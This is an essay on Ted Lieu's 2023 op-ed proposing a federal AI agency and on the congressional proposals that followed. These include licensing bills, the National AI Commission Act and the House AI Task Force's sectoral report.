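# Ted Lieu's 2023 call for a federal AI agency and the bills that followed

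## The January 2023 op-ed and its argument for an agency

Ted Lieu is a Democratic member of the U.S. House of Representatives from the Los Angeles area. He studied computer science at Stanford and law at Georgetown, served as an Air Force lawyer and entered the House in 2015, according to *Congressman Ted Lieu* (Selvin, 2023), a profile for a UCLA magazine. On 23 January 2023, The New York Times published his opinion article *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, in which he called on Congress to create a federal agency to regulate artificial intelligence, beginning with a commission to work out its design. Lieu later co-led the House AI Task Force, which reported in December 2024, and proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus that November.

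His proposal depends on how federal law gets made. A statute, which is a law passed by Congress and normally signed by the president, can set up an agency and give it power to write rules on a subject. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes this process, called rulemaking, in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026). An agency generally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a final rule, which has the force of law. An advisory commission has no such power. It studies a question and sends Congress recommendations, which Congress is free to ignore.

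Many American regulators cover a field rather than a technology. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical products whether or not they contain software, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does the same for cars. Sectoral regulation means leaving AI to agencies like these. Lieu wanted a dedicated agency whose main job would be to write and enforce rules for AI.

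### ChatGPT's paragraph and H.Res. 66

OpenAI (2022) had released ChatGPT as a free research preview less than eight weeks before the article appeared, warning that it "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers." Lieu asked it for "an attention grabbing first paragraph of an Op-Ed" on the case for regulating AI. Within seconds, it produced a paragraph about autonomous weapons in the streets, biased AI systems making decisions about people's lives and hackers using AI for devastating cyberattacks. Lieu used it as his opening. His second paragraph begins "I didn't write the above paragraph" and gives the prompt in full. Selvin reports that Lieu wrote the rest of the article himself.

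The paragraph ChatGPT wrote showed readers who had not tried the program how fluent it was. It is poor evidence that the dangers it described were real, because Lieu had asked for an argument in favor of regulation, and ChatGPT could presumably have argued the opposite case as well. Two of the paragraph's three dangers, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, do not come up again in the part Lieu wrote.

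Three days later he introduced a House resolution written entirely by ChatGPT. His office published the prompt in *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It began "You are Congressman Ted Lieu" and requested a comprehensive resolution supporting Congress focusing on AI. The resolution, H.Res. 66, *Expressing support for Congress to focus on artificial intelligence* (2023), is 168 words long, according to Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not*. Lieu did not need to edit it, according to TIME. According to the preamble, AI could raise productivity and improve health care, and Congress has a responsibility to keep it safe and ethical and to spread its benefits widely. In the single operative sentence, the House "supports Congress focusing on AI" to those ends.

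A resolution of this kind records the opinion of one chamber. It does not go to the Senate or the president, and it creates no duties. H.Res. 66 does not mention an agency or a commission, so it was more a demonstration of the technology than a step in Lieu's plan. The House sent it to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on the day he introduced it, and Congress Docket's record (2023) lists no later action.

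### From the harms to the agency

Lieu opens the op-ed with uses of AI he likes, including navigation, fraud detection and early diagnosis of disease, then turns to its harms. Some are "merely disruptive," such as essays that teachers cannot tell from a student's own work. His example of harm that could be deadly is a crash on Thanksgiving Day 2022, when a Tesla stopped suddenly in San Francisco's Yerba Buena Tunnel and caused a pileup that injured nine people. He wrote that the car's "full self-driving" feature had apparently malfunctioned, but that the exact cause was not yet certain. According to federal data described in CNN's *Tesla-induced pileup involved driver-assist tech, government data reveals* (2023), the car's driver-assistance software was on within 30 seconds of the crash, which is consistent with a malfunction but does not prove one.

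NHTSA, an existing regulator, had already sent a special investigation team to the tunnel crash, and in June 2022 it had stepped up a wider investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. The Intercept (2023) reported that NHTSA's data listed 273 known crashes involving Autopilot over about a year. Bryan Reimer, a vehicle researcher at MIT, questioned the agency's pace, asking CNN how many more crashes there would be before it released its findings.

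Lieu wrote one sentence about social media, saying its algorithms had helped radicalize foreign terrorists and domestic white supremacists. He offered no evidence for this in the op-ed. He wrote more about facial recognition. Police systems are less accurate for people with darker skin, he said, and so can wrongly identify innocent people as suspects. Madison Square Garden Entertainment, which runs the New York arena, had used the technology to turn away lawyers whose firms represented clients suing the company. A rule on accuracy would protect wrongly identified suspects but not the lawyers, whom the system identified correctly.

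Lieu argues from AI's harms to the need for an agency by drawing on his experience with a single bill. He and his staff spent more than two years drafting the Facial Recognition Act, H.R. 9061, with privacy and technology experts, and he introduced it with three other Democrats in September 2022. According to *Representative Lieu Introduces Bill to Limit Law Enforcement Face Surveillance* (2022), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, the bill would have required police to get a warrant before a face recognition search and banned the technology at protests, on body cameras, on live video and in immigration enforcement. Laperruque (2022), writing for the legal site Lawfare, saw consensus in Congress that facial recognition needed limits, but far too little action, and hoped the bill would restart the debate. The last action listed on BillTrack50 is the bill's referral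 to a subcommittee on 1 November 2022. The bill covered only law enforcement, so it would not have applied to Madison Square Garden even if it had passed.

Lieu concluded that it would be "virtually impossible" for Congress to pass a separate law for each use of AI. One bill is a small sample, but his conclusion is hard to dispute. His argument for a new agency is weaker, because Congress has other options. Laws on discrimination, consumer deception and product safety apply whether or not a company uses AI, as the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, notes in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). That is hard to reconcile with Lieu's phrase "virtually zero regulation of A.I." Congress could also strengthen the sectoral regulators. The House AI Task Force that Lieu co-led later endorsed a sectoral structure, as the Computing Research Association noted in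 *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024).

AI Now also supplies much of the answer Lieu could give. It says existing law mostly applies after the harm is done, is enforced by underfunded regulators, and carries fines that are trivial for large technology firms. These weaknesses are a good reason to want something stronger than the law of 2023, though they less clearly justify a single new agency.

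### Speed, expertise and reversing mistakes

Lieu argued that an agency has three advantages over Congress: it is nimbler, it has experts on its staff, and it can reverse a decision that turns out wrong.

An agency can move quickly only after Congress passes a statute giving it powers. Supporters would first have to build a coalition, the slow work that held up the facial recognition bill, and this time the subject would be much larger. Writing rules then takes more time. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) traced 16 rules at four regulators from the start of work to publication. They took just over four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. The FDA, which Lieu cited as his precedent, was the slowest of the four, averaging seven years. At the overall average, a rule begun on the day of the op-ed would be ready in early 2027.

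GAO warned that its 16 rules were not representative, and other estimates are lower. The advocacy group Public Citizen, in *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, put the average for economically significant rules at 2.4 years, though those finished in 2015 had taken 3.4. The libertarian Cato Institute found a median of 401 days. The estimates differ partly because Cato counted from the first notice, while GAO counted from when an agency took up the issue. For most of GAO's rules, drafting the proposal took at least as long as everything after it.

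But Lieu claimed only that an agency is nimbler than Congress, and the evidence for that is stronger. Two years of work on facial recognition had produced a bill but no law. Federal agencies publish over 2,000 final rules a year, by GAO's 2026 count, and in an emergency they can issue a binding rule first and take comments afterward. Of 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, agencies issued 128 without a prior proposal, many of them during the Covid-19 pandemic. An AI agency could issue rules this way after a serious incident, but it would probably have to propose its ordinary standards and take comments before making them final.

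An AI agency would also need a source of expertise. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied FDA-style oversight for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. In *Safe before sale* (2023), it worried that a regulator comes to depend on the companies it oversees when industry holds most of the knowledge. But AI Now credits the FDA with much of what the public knows about how drugs work, because companies had to do the research to get their products approved. An AI agency might learn in the same way if its statute let it demand evidence from developers, and it would achieve much less by hiring experts without that power.

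An agency normally has to repeat the notice and comment process to repeal a rule, so reversing a mistake is slower than Lieu made it sound. Congress has sometimes been fast at this. Under the Congressional Review Act, which gives it a short procedure for striking down recent rules, it repealed 15 of them in an average of 48 days, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. But that procedure can only cancel a rule, so an agency is still better for correcting one bad number in a technical standard and keeping the rest. The ability to change course also raises a political objection. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that the White House would control such an agency, and prefers independent standard-setting and auditing.

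### The FDA as precedent

Lieu anticipated the complaint that nobody understands AI well enough to regulate it. He wrote that how molecules interact with millions of different people is also complicated and poorly understood, yet Congress created the FDA to regulate drugs. Others had already made this comparison. AI Now lists several people who have, including the lawyer Andrew Tutt, who called for "An FDA for Algorithms."

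Lieu's point answers the complaint, because the FDA can judge a drug by its trial results even where the chemistry is obscure. But trials work because the company submits a defined product for a stated use, so the FDA can assess whether the drug is safe and effective for the intended patients. A general-purpose model has no stated use. The program that drafted Lieu's paragraph could also help debug code, and OpenAI could not have listed in advance everything people would ask of it. AI Now concluded that the FDA's approach applies best to particular applications of AI. It considered identifying all possible harms of foundation models beforehand "potentially intractable."

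The Ada Lovelace Institute saw the same difficulty and still recommended an approval requirement for foundation models, with the burden of proof on the developer. A fault in a base model can spread to every product built on it, so the model is an obvious place to catch it. Sector regulators would then review risky uses separately, so the initial approval would not have to cover every purpose. This is a fair reply to the objection about stated uses. The proposal still lacks an equivalent of the clinical trial, and the institute accepted that regulators might have to invent new methods for some of the risks. *Certified Safe* (2024) also makes a case for approval regulation of frontier AI (the most capable models), once certain groundwork is in place.

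The FDA has found narrow AI easier to regulate than general-purpose AI. *Certified Safe* notes that by May 2024 the agency had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Yet in the fall of 2026 it was still asking the public how to regulate devices built on generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, and it received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

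Politicians still make the comparison with the FDA. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing new models only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug." Two months later the outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

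### What the agency would cover

When Lieu's op-ed appeared in January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already published a second draft of its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to handling risks such as algorithmic bias. It released the final version three days after the op-ed. Lieu praised the work but objected that it was nonbinding and had no compliance mechanisms. He was right, but the objection supports binding rules in general, which existing regulators could enforce. Selvin reports that later in 2023 Lieu thought laws adopting NIST's standards would be a good first step. However, the framework describes how to manage risk and sets no minimum standard. Someone would have to turn it into requirements that a company can meet or fail, and a specialist agency could plausibly do that.

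Lieu wrote that going straight to a federal agency "would not pass Congress," so he would first propose a nonpartisan commission to recommend how to structure the agency, which types of AI to regulate and what standards to apply. The bill to create the commission followed later that year. The plan was realistic about Congress and sensible for a technology that few members understood. It assumed that there should be an agency but left open nearly everything that the agency's statute would have to contain.

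Lieu's article gives only two examples to show which AI should be regulated. He wrote that the AI in a smart toaster may not need regulation, but the AI in a self-driving car with a top speed above 100 miles per hour does. Few people would disagree, but the examples give little guidance on other systems. The toaster and the car each have one purpose, and they differ in how much physical damage a failure can do. By that measure, the cameras at Madison Square Garden may not need regulation either, though Lieu plainly wanted rules for them. A chatbot is even harder to classify, since the same model might suggest a recipe or advise a patient about medication.

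The car example also raises a question of jurisdiction, because NHTSA already regulates cars. Lieu did not explain whether the new agency would take over that work, write standards for NHTSA to apply, or deal only with gaps between existing regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested one workable division, in which a new regulator would oversee foundation models and sector agencies would oversee their uses. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper is more precise about which products deserve scrutiny than Lieu's examples of the toaster and the car. It considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

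The article does not mention job losses, help with making biological weapons, or loss of control (the possibility that AI systems will act against the wishes of the people running them and resist correction), all of which later became central to the debate. The closest it comes to loss of control is the image of weapons roaming the streets, which ChatGPT wrote. The omission was understandable in January 2023, when the best-known AI system answered questions in a chat window, but it left Lieu without what may be the strongest argument for his agency. A federal regulator already dealt with car crashes, and discrimination was already illegal in many settings, but no sectoral regulator had the job of checking whether a general-purpose model would stay under its developer's control. Lieu took up part of this subject in an April 2023 bill, described by Selvin, to bar federal money for any nuclear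 launch without "meaningful human control."

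## Reception, and other proposals in Congress in 2023

The first news stories about the op-ed generally reported Lieu's call for an agency. MediaPost's *Lawmaker Proposes Agency To Oversee Artificial Intelligence* led with it and did not mention ChatGPT. Hachman's *Congressman calls for a federal Department of AI to prevent Skynet* (2023), in PCWorld, put the agency in its headline with a joke about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films. HotHardware's *Congressman Calls For Federal AI Regulation* made the same joke and described the agency in its opening paragraph. The Hill's *Ted Lieu* (2023) was mostly about ChatGPT and the risks of AI, and mentioned the agency only in the last two paragraphs.

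The proposed agency got much less attention once Lieu introduced his ChatGPT-written resolution on 26 January. Roll Call led with the resolution and gave the agency one sentence. NBC News' *AI wrote a bill to regulate AI* mentioned the commission but not the agency it was supposed to design. A blog post at MSNBC praised Lieu for "removing the mystique from AI" but left out the agency, as did Spectrum News' *Lieu's ChatGPT resolution seeks better understanding of AI* (2023) in March. TIME's profile of him later in the year opened with the resolution. The stunt made Lieu better known, but much of the publicity went to the resolution, which did not include his main proposal, the agency.

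Kelley's *Why Two Lawmakers Turned to AI to Advocate for Its Own Regulation* (2023), on the government technology site Nextgov, quoted Lieu's case for "a general agency" from a Washington Post interview on 1 February. In that interview, Lieu also conceded that AI would eliminate some jobs as well as create others, a subject the op-ed did not address. MeriTalk's coverage of the same interview focused on the commission.

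Experts said little about the agency. The New York Times seems to have published no letters about the op-ed, and no policy institute seems to have answered it directly. In a Spectrum News interview about the resolution, David Broniatowski of George Washington University welcomed Congress's interest but wanted research first on how training data shape a model's output. Sarah T. Roberts, who studies AI at UCLA, told Selvin that she supported the commission but feared it would be "too beholden to industry." The clearest endorsement of the agency came from Dorothy McGee, a second-year law student, in UNC School of Law's *Are We Letting AI Regulate Itself?*, which largely repeats Lieu's reasoning.

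### Stoller's charge of inconsistency

Matt Stoller, a writer on monopoly power, objected on the day of publication. He tweeted that Lieu's essay was interesting, but that there was no way to square it with "his libertarian view that regulation of algorithms is unconstitutional."

Lieu and Stoller had argued about this before. On 11 December 2018, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai testified before the House Judiciary Committee, where Republicans accused the company of bias against conservatives. Lieu called much of the hearing a waste of time because the First Amendment protects the speech of private companies. He said that even if Google was biased, it had the right to be, according to D'Onfro at CNBC. Stoller, then at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, challenged him on Twitter, according to Townhall. Lieu replied that he would like to regulate Fox News but that the First Amendment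 stopped him, which was "ultimately a good thing in the long run." He told CNN much the same the next day, according to The Washington Times (2018).

All of these remarks are about the content of speech. The Washington Free Beacon reported that Lieu also told Pichai that Google "does have to follow corporate laws and other laws," a statement that is hard to reconcile with a belief that algorithms are beyond regulation. There seems to be no record of him saying that they are, so Stoller overstated his position. A safety standard for self-driving cars, or an accuracy standard for police face recognition, would not conflict with anything Lieu said in 2018.

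The charge is stronger against the op-ed's sentence on social media, where Lieu blamed algorithms for radicalizing terrorists and white supremacists. An agency could restrict which posts a platform's algorithm promotes, but that comes close to regulating content. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* warns that some laws of this kind "would be flatly unconstitutional." Lieu did not explain in the op-ed how his agency would address radicalization within the limit he had defended to Stoller.

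### From Auchincloss's speech to the licensing proposals

Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, read a speech written by ChatGPT on the House floor on 25 January, the day before Lieu introduced his resolution. Auchincloss had asked for 100 words and refined the prompt several times, according to his office's *ChatGPT goes to Washington* (2023). His staff believed it was the first AI-written speech read in Congress. Kelley presented both Lieu and Auchincloss as using AI to argue for regulating it, but the official text of Auchincloss's speech, *Cementing the United States-Israel AI Partnership* (2023), announces a bill for a joint research center with Israel and proposes no rules or regulator. Auchincloss did tell Kelley that he wanted an early debate, so that Congress would not be "10 years behind the ball" as it had been on social media.

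In March, The New York Times reported that few lawmakers were acting on AI. The idea of an agency got a much larger audience on 16 May, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened much as Lieu had, by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. Altman suggested that the government might require licenses and tests for models "above a threshold of capabilities," according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). When Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, then asked what he would do, Altman said he would form a new agency to license such models, with the power to revoke licenses and enforce safety standards, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023).

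Altman was more specific than Lieu had been. He said the agency should regulate the most capable systems, and he named the main power it would need. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, instead wanted rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk was greatest, and none for the technology itself. But senators from both parties liked the idea of an agency. The law firm Pillsbury counted the Democrats Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham as supporters. Altman's own enthusiasm faded. When he testified again in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down," according to Fortune (2025).

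Two days after the 2023 hearing, Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, and Welch introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act, S. 1671. Bennet had first proposed it in 2022, and the new version covered AI more explicitly, according to The Hill's *Colorado senator proposes special regulator for Big Tech and AI* (2023). The commission would have been a regulator that could make rules, unlike the advisory panel Lieu planned. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2024), from Bennet's office, describes five commissioners, no more than three from one party, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. They could investigate companies, require audits of algorithms and fine a platform up to 15 percent of its annual global revenue. The budget would start at $100 million and rise to $500 million by the fifth year.

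Bennet had thus settled many of the questions that Lieu wanted to leave to experts, but for a different industry. The bill defined a digital platform as an online service that connects consumers with each other or with sellers, including services whose content comes mainly from algorithms. That definition would plausibly cover a chatbot, but it would not cover the Tesla in the tunnel or a police department's face recognition system, two of Lieu's main examples.

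Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, took a slower approach. His SAFE Innovation framework, which he presented on 21 June, listed aims (security, accountability, protecting democratic foundations, explainability and innovation) but did not propose a regulator. Schumer planned a series of closed forums with executives and other experts to work out the legislation. After the first, in September, Bennet (2023) wrote to him that the moment "requires a new federal agency," and cited the FDA as a precedent, as Lieu had.

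On 27 July Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. Its commission would license the largest online platforms and could revoke a license for repeated serious misconduct. The bill dealt mostly with competition, privacy and the power of large technology companies, and AI was a side issue. On 8 September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, outlined the proposal closest to what Lieu had asked for. An independent oversight body would license advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Unlike Bennet's bill, this proposal would have covered both ChatGPT, which wrote Lieu's first paragraph, and facial recognition, on which he had spent two years. But it lacked the detail that a statute needs.

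| Date in 2023 | Proposal | Body proposed | What it would cover | Powers | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Lieu's op-ed | Dedicated AI agency, after an advisory commission | For the commission to recommend | Binding regulation, details left open | A bill for the commission followed in 2023 |
| 25 January | Auchincloss's speech | US-Israel research center | Joint AI research | None over companies | Announced a research bill, not regulation |
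| 16 May | Altman's testimony | Licensing agency | Models above a capability threshold | Grant and revoke licenses, enforce safety standards | Testimony only; Altman later wanted lighter rules |
| 18 May | Bennet and Welch, S. 1671 | Five-member commission | Digital platforms, including their algorithms | Rules, investigations, audits, fines | Expired with that Congress in January 2025 |
| 21 June | Schumer's SAFE Innovation framework | None | AI in general | None; a set of aims for legislation | Led to forums and a Senate policy roadmap in May 2024 |
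| 27 July | Warren and Graham, S. 2597 | Commission for digital platforms | Online platforms, with licenses for the largest | Rules, lawsuits, revocable licenses | Expired with that Congress in January 2025 |
| 8 September | Blumenthal and Hawley's framework | Independent oversight body | Advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Licensing and audits | Remained an outline in 2023 |

Lieu was early, but he did not originate the idea. Bennet's first bill and Tutt's proposal for an "FDA for Algorithms" both predate the op-ed. The AI Now Institute cites a poll from January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, in which 52 percent of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. Lieu called for an agency devoted to AI, as a sitting member of Congress, sixteen weeks before Altman's testimony. No available evidence links the later proposals to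 him. Axios (2023) reported that Bennet's idea "gained steam" after the Altman hearing, and did not credit the op-ed.

### The case against a new agency

Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two critics of technology regulation, published the fullest objection in R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. They were responding to the May hearing and did not name Lieu. The article appeared on 5 June, and the next day R Street co-hosted a debate called "Does the US Need a New AI Regulator?" (Technology Liberation Front, 2023).

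Chilson and Thierer argued that the country already has plenty of regulators. NHTSA, the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can take unsafe products off the market, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive ones. State law also covers some uses of AI. One of Lieu's examples, Madison Square Garden's exclusion of lawyers, was already in court. MediaPost noted that lawyers who had been turned away were suing under a New York law that requires entertainment venues to admit adult ticket holders, with an exception for sports events.

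Chilson and Thierer accept that AI has a common core of technical knowledge, and that gathering it in one place may have some advantage. But deciding how to regulate AI in policing or transportation, they argue, requires knowledge of those fields, which existing agencies have. An agency covering every use of AI would need such knowledge for every field, and would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy. This is a serious problem for Lieu, who wanted experts to make the decisions but had not settled what expertise they would need. The objection is weaker against Altman's agency, which would test the most capable models before anyone had put them to a particular use. That work is mostly technical, and none of the regulators on Chilson and Thierer's list was responsible for it.

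When Bennet and Welch introduced their bill, they said that the Justice Department and the FTC "lack the expert staff and resources necessary for robust oversight" and that existing statutes limit both to reacting case by case, according to Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023). Congress could fix the shortage of staff and resources by giving the FTC more money, but removing the statutory limits would take a new statute, with or without a new agency.

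Critics also feared regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Chilson and Thierer thought the risk was highest for regulators of a single industry, because established firms help write the rules and gain when the rules raise their rivals' costs. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* described Altman's testimony as a way for a company that expects regulation to "help mold it." Altman called the worry about capture a "transparently, intellectually dishonest response," according to Reason. His reply did not address the worry, since the agency could have ended up serving OpenAI even if he was sincere.

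Bennet's bill had some protections, including conflict-of-interest rules and an independent review after five years that would recommend whether to keep the commission. It also gave industry a formal role in drafting standards. Representatives of the platforms would hold six of the 18 seats on a Code Council, which would draft standards for the commission to accept or reject.

The third objection was the burden on small firms. A large company can afford lawyers and audits that a start-up cannot, and Chilson and Thierer expected a new agency to hold back open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. Supporters of an agency mostly answered by narrowing its reach. Altman's threshold would exempt less capable models, Bennet's bill excluded small businesses, and Warren and Graham would license only the largest platforms. These exemptions address much of the objection.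 They would not help a small laboratory or an open-source project that built a model above Altman's threshold, but the burden might be justified in that case because a small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

Chilson and Thierer added that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so a formal assessment could be out of date before anyone finished it. A Brookings essay accepted that old-style micromanagement would slow AI's benefits, and proposed a new agency that would fit its oversight to the risk of each use and rely on behavioral codes. Bennet's Code Council would work roughly this way. It would have six months to a year to recommend a code, and the commission would then have 45 to 90 days to decide. If the commission kept to its deadlines, a standard could take effect within about 15 months, much faster than the four-year average GAO found for ordinary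 rules. That is still slow compared with weekly updates, so the codes would have to set lasting duties, such as testing a model before release, and let the technical details change.

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who later led the House AI Task Force with Lieu, has described a choice between a new agency that licenses AI across the economy and existing regulators that handle it in their own fields. He prefers the second, arguing that it is easier to teach the FDA about AI than to teach a new agency everything the FDA knows about keeping patients safe. He is probably right about medical devices, but general-purpose models had no comparable regulator.

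## From a commission to existing regulators, 2023 to early 2026

Lieu later moved close to Obernolte's position, but he began with the commission he had promised in the op-ed. On 20 June 2023 he introduced H.R. 4223, the *National AI Commission Act* (2023), with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat.

### The National AI Commission Act

The bill would have created an independent commission of 20 people in the legislative branch, ten chosen by each party. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House and Senate would each appoint three members, for a total of six per party. The president would appoint the remaining eight, four of them freely. For the other four, the opposing party's leader in each chamber would submit five names, and the president would pick two from each list.

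Lieu's op-ed had called for a nonpartisan commission. The bill split the panel evenly between the two parties' appointees, which is closer to bipartisan than nonpartisan, and included no voting rules to settle a tie.

Each member needed a background in computer science or technical AI work, civil society, industry and workforce, or government. No one background could account for a majority. The commission would first review how federal agencies divided AI oversight, whether they had the capacity for it, and whether their approaches were consistent. It would then recommend any new structures and develop binding rules based on risk, sorting uses of AI into unacceptable, high or limited, and minimal risk. The European Union was writing similar categories into its AI Act at the time.

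If the bill had become law on the day Lieu introduced it, and everyone had used all the time allowed, the calendar would have looked like this:

| Step | Deadline in the bill | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of members | 45 days after enactment | 4 August 2023 |
| First meeting | 60 days after enactment | 19 August 2023 |
| Interim report, with any urgent proposals | Six months after all appointments | 4 February 2024 |
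| Final report, with a binding framework | Six months after the interim report | 4 August 2024 |
| Follow-up report | One year after the final report | 4 August 2025 |
| End of the commission | 30 days after the follow-up report | 3 September 2025 |

Congress would therefore have received full recommendations about 18 months after the op-ed, and would still have had to pass a statute. The bill stated that it was not meant to hold up other AI legislation, and Lieu told Selvin that "nothing precludes us from passing regulation in the meantime." He was legally correct, but members who wanted to delay could have cited the unfinished study.

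The commission would have had little power to gather information. The bill required federal agencies to give it information on request but included no subpoena power, so an AI company could have refused to provide any. The commission could then only have notified congressional committees and "appropriate investigative authorities." The bill let it hire staff and borrow federal employees but provided no funding.

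The bill also went less far than the op-ed, in which Lieu had wanted a commission to advise on how to structure a federal agency. The bill's commission would recommend "any governmental structures that may be needed," and could have concluded that existing agencies were enough. But it could not have recommended only voluntary standards, because its final report had to recommend a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework." The bill also required the commission to study whether a single structure could oversee powerful general-purpose systems. This improved on the op-ed, which had said little about these systems, although they fit worst with sectoral regulation.

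Leaving the agency question open helped Lieu attract supporters who wanted different things. His office published their statements in *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023). Lisa Gilbert of Public Citizen said it "just makes sense" to have a commission advise on regulation and "a potential new agency." The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, wanted a centralized authority over advanced AI. But Jason Oxman, who led the trade group Information Technology Industry Council, praised policymakers for trying to understand AI "before considering how it might be regulated."

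Sarah T. Roberts, the UCLA researcher who backed the bill, worried about its timing. "It's so late in the game," she told Selvin. She also wanted conversations with the public instead of "closed-door meetings with invited parties." The limit on members' backgrounds only partly answered her fear of industry influence, since a computer scientist employed by an AI company could have counted as a technical expert. The bill had no conflict-of-interest rules and did not require the commission to hold public hearings or publish its reports, which would go to Congress and the president. These gaps are surprising because Lieu promoted the commission as a transparent way to make policy. That September he complained that the public had "no idea" what technology executives had told senators at Schumer's closed forum, according to MeriTalk.

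The bill had 11 sponsors, six Democrats and five Republicans, but LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) lists no action after its referral to the House science committee on the day it was introduced. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. Lieu's office had announced that Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, would introduce a companion bill in the Senate. There seems to be no record that Schatz did so or that Lieu reintroduced the bill in the next Congress.

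### The House AI Task Force

In February 2024, when the commission's interim report would have been due, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up their own study group, the House AI Task Force, which did not require a statute. Each appointed 12 House members, with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair. The Task Force consulted more than 100 outside experts, but its members were all politicians, whereas Lieu's commission would have put experts in charge. Of the commission bill's 11 sponsors, only Lieu and Eshoo served on the Task Force.

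The Task Force delivered a 273-page report on 17 December 2024. In *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) count 66 key findings and 85 recommendations across 15 policy areas. The report's seven guiding principles include regulating AI by sector and taking an incremental approach.

Obernolte explained the second principle by saying it would be foolish to think Congress knew enough to "pass one big bill next month" and be finished. He and other members also favored sector-specific rules over universal bureaucracies and licensing regimes, according to Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024). That position conflicted with Altman's proposal for a licensing agency and with the Blumenthal-Hawley framework.

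NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, went further, writing in *The 119th Congress Should Listen to the 118th on AI* that the Task Force had "unequivocally rejected" a new AI agency. This is a fair account of Obernolte's view, but it probably reads too much into the principle of sectoral regulation. A sectoral structure rules out an agency that regulates AI everywhere, but it could still allow a small regulator of general-purpose models if Congress decided that no existing agency covered them. Obernolte said the report was meant to fill gaps in existing oversight.

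Kudrin and colleagues note that the report recommends giving sectoral regulators the resources and knowledge to deal with AI risks in their own fields. It describes several ways Congress could preempt state AI laws, but recommends only studying the issue. It neither recommends nor rules out restrictions on open models, whose developers release the underlying parameters.

In *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), a release from Jeffries's office, Lieu called the report "only the first step" and acknowledged that "we don't know what we don't know." He later described it as unanimous. Two years after calling for a dedicated AI agency, he had agreed to a report that pointed Congress towards existing regulators.

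### How Lieu's position changed

The change had started before the Task Force existed. At a Washington Post event in September 2023, Lieu described a large ocean of AI that Congress did not need to regulate, including his smart toaster, and a small lake of AI that it might. The lake held three kinds: AI that can destroy the world, AI that can kill individual people, and AI that harms society, for instance by discriminating in hiring.

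This scheme was more useful than the op-ed's examples of a toaster and a car, because it separated harms that call for different responses. For AI that can kill individuals, such as AI in planes, trains and cars, Lieu wanted "more AI trained regulators" who understood how AI worked in each sector. He thought harms to society were the hardest to deal with. MeriTalk's account of the event does not mention a regulator for AI that can destroy the world, and no sector agency obviously has that job. A general-purpose model is as hard to place in this scheme as it was in the op-ed's.

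Lieu had become more worried about the most extreme risks since the op-ed. By June 2023 he had signed a public statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." He was apparently the only elected official to sign, according to *Bipartisan bill proposes blue-ribbon panel to address AI risks, regulations* (2023), a news article on his office's website. But he was less sure that Congress should act quickly. At the September event he said it could be too early to legislate. If asked to regulate AI the following week, he said, "I don't know how we would even define it."

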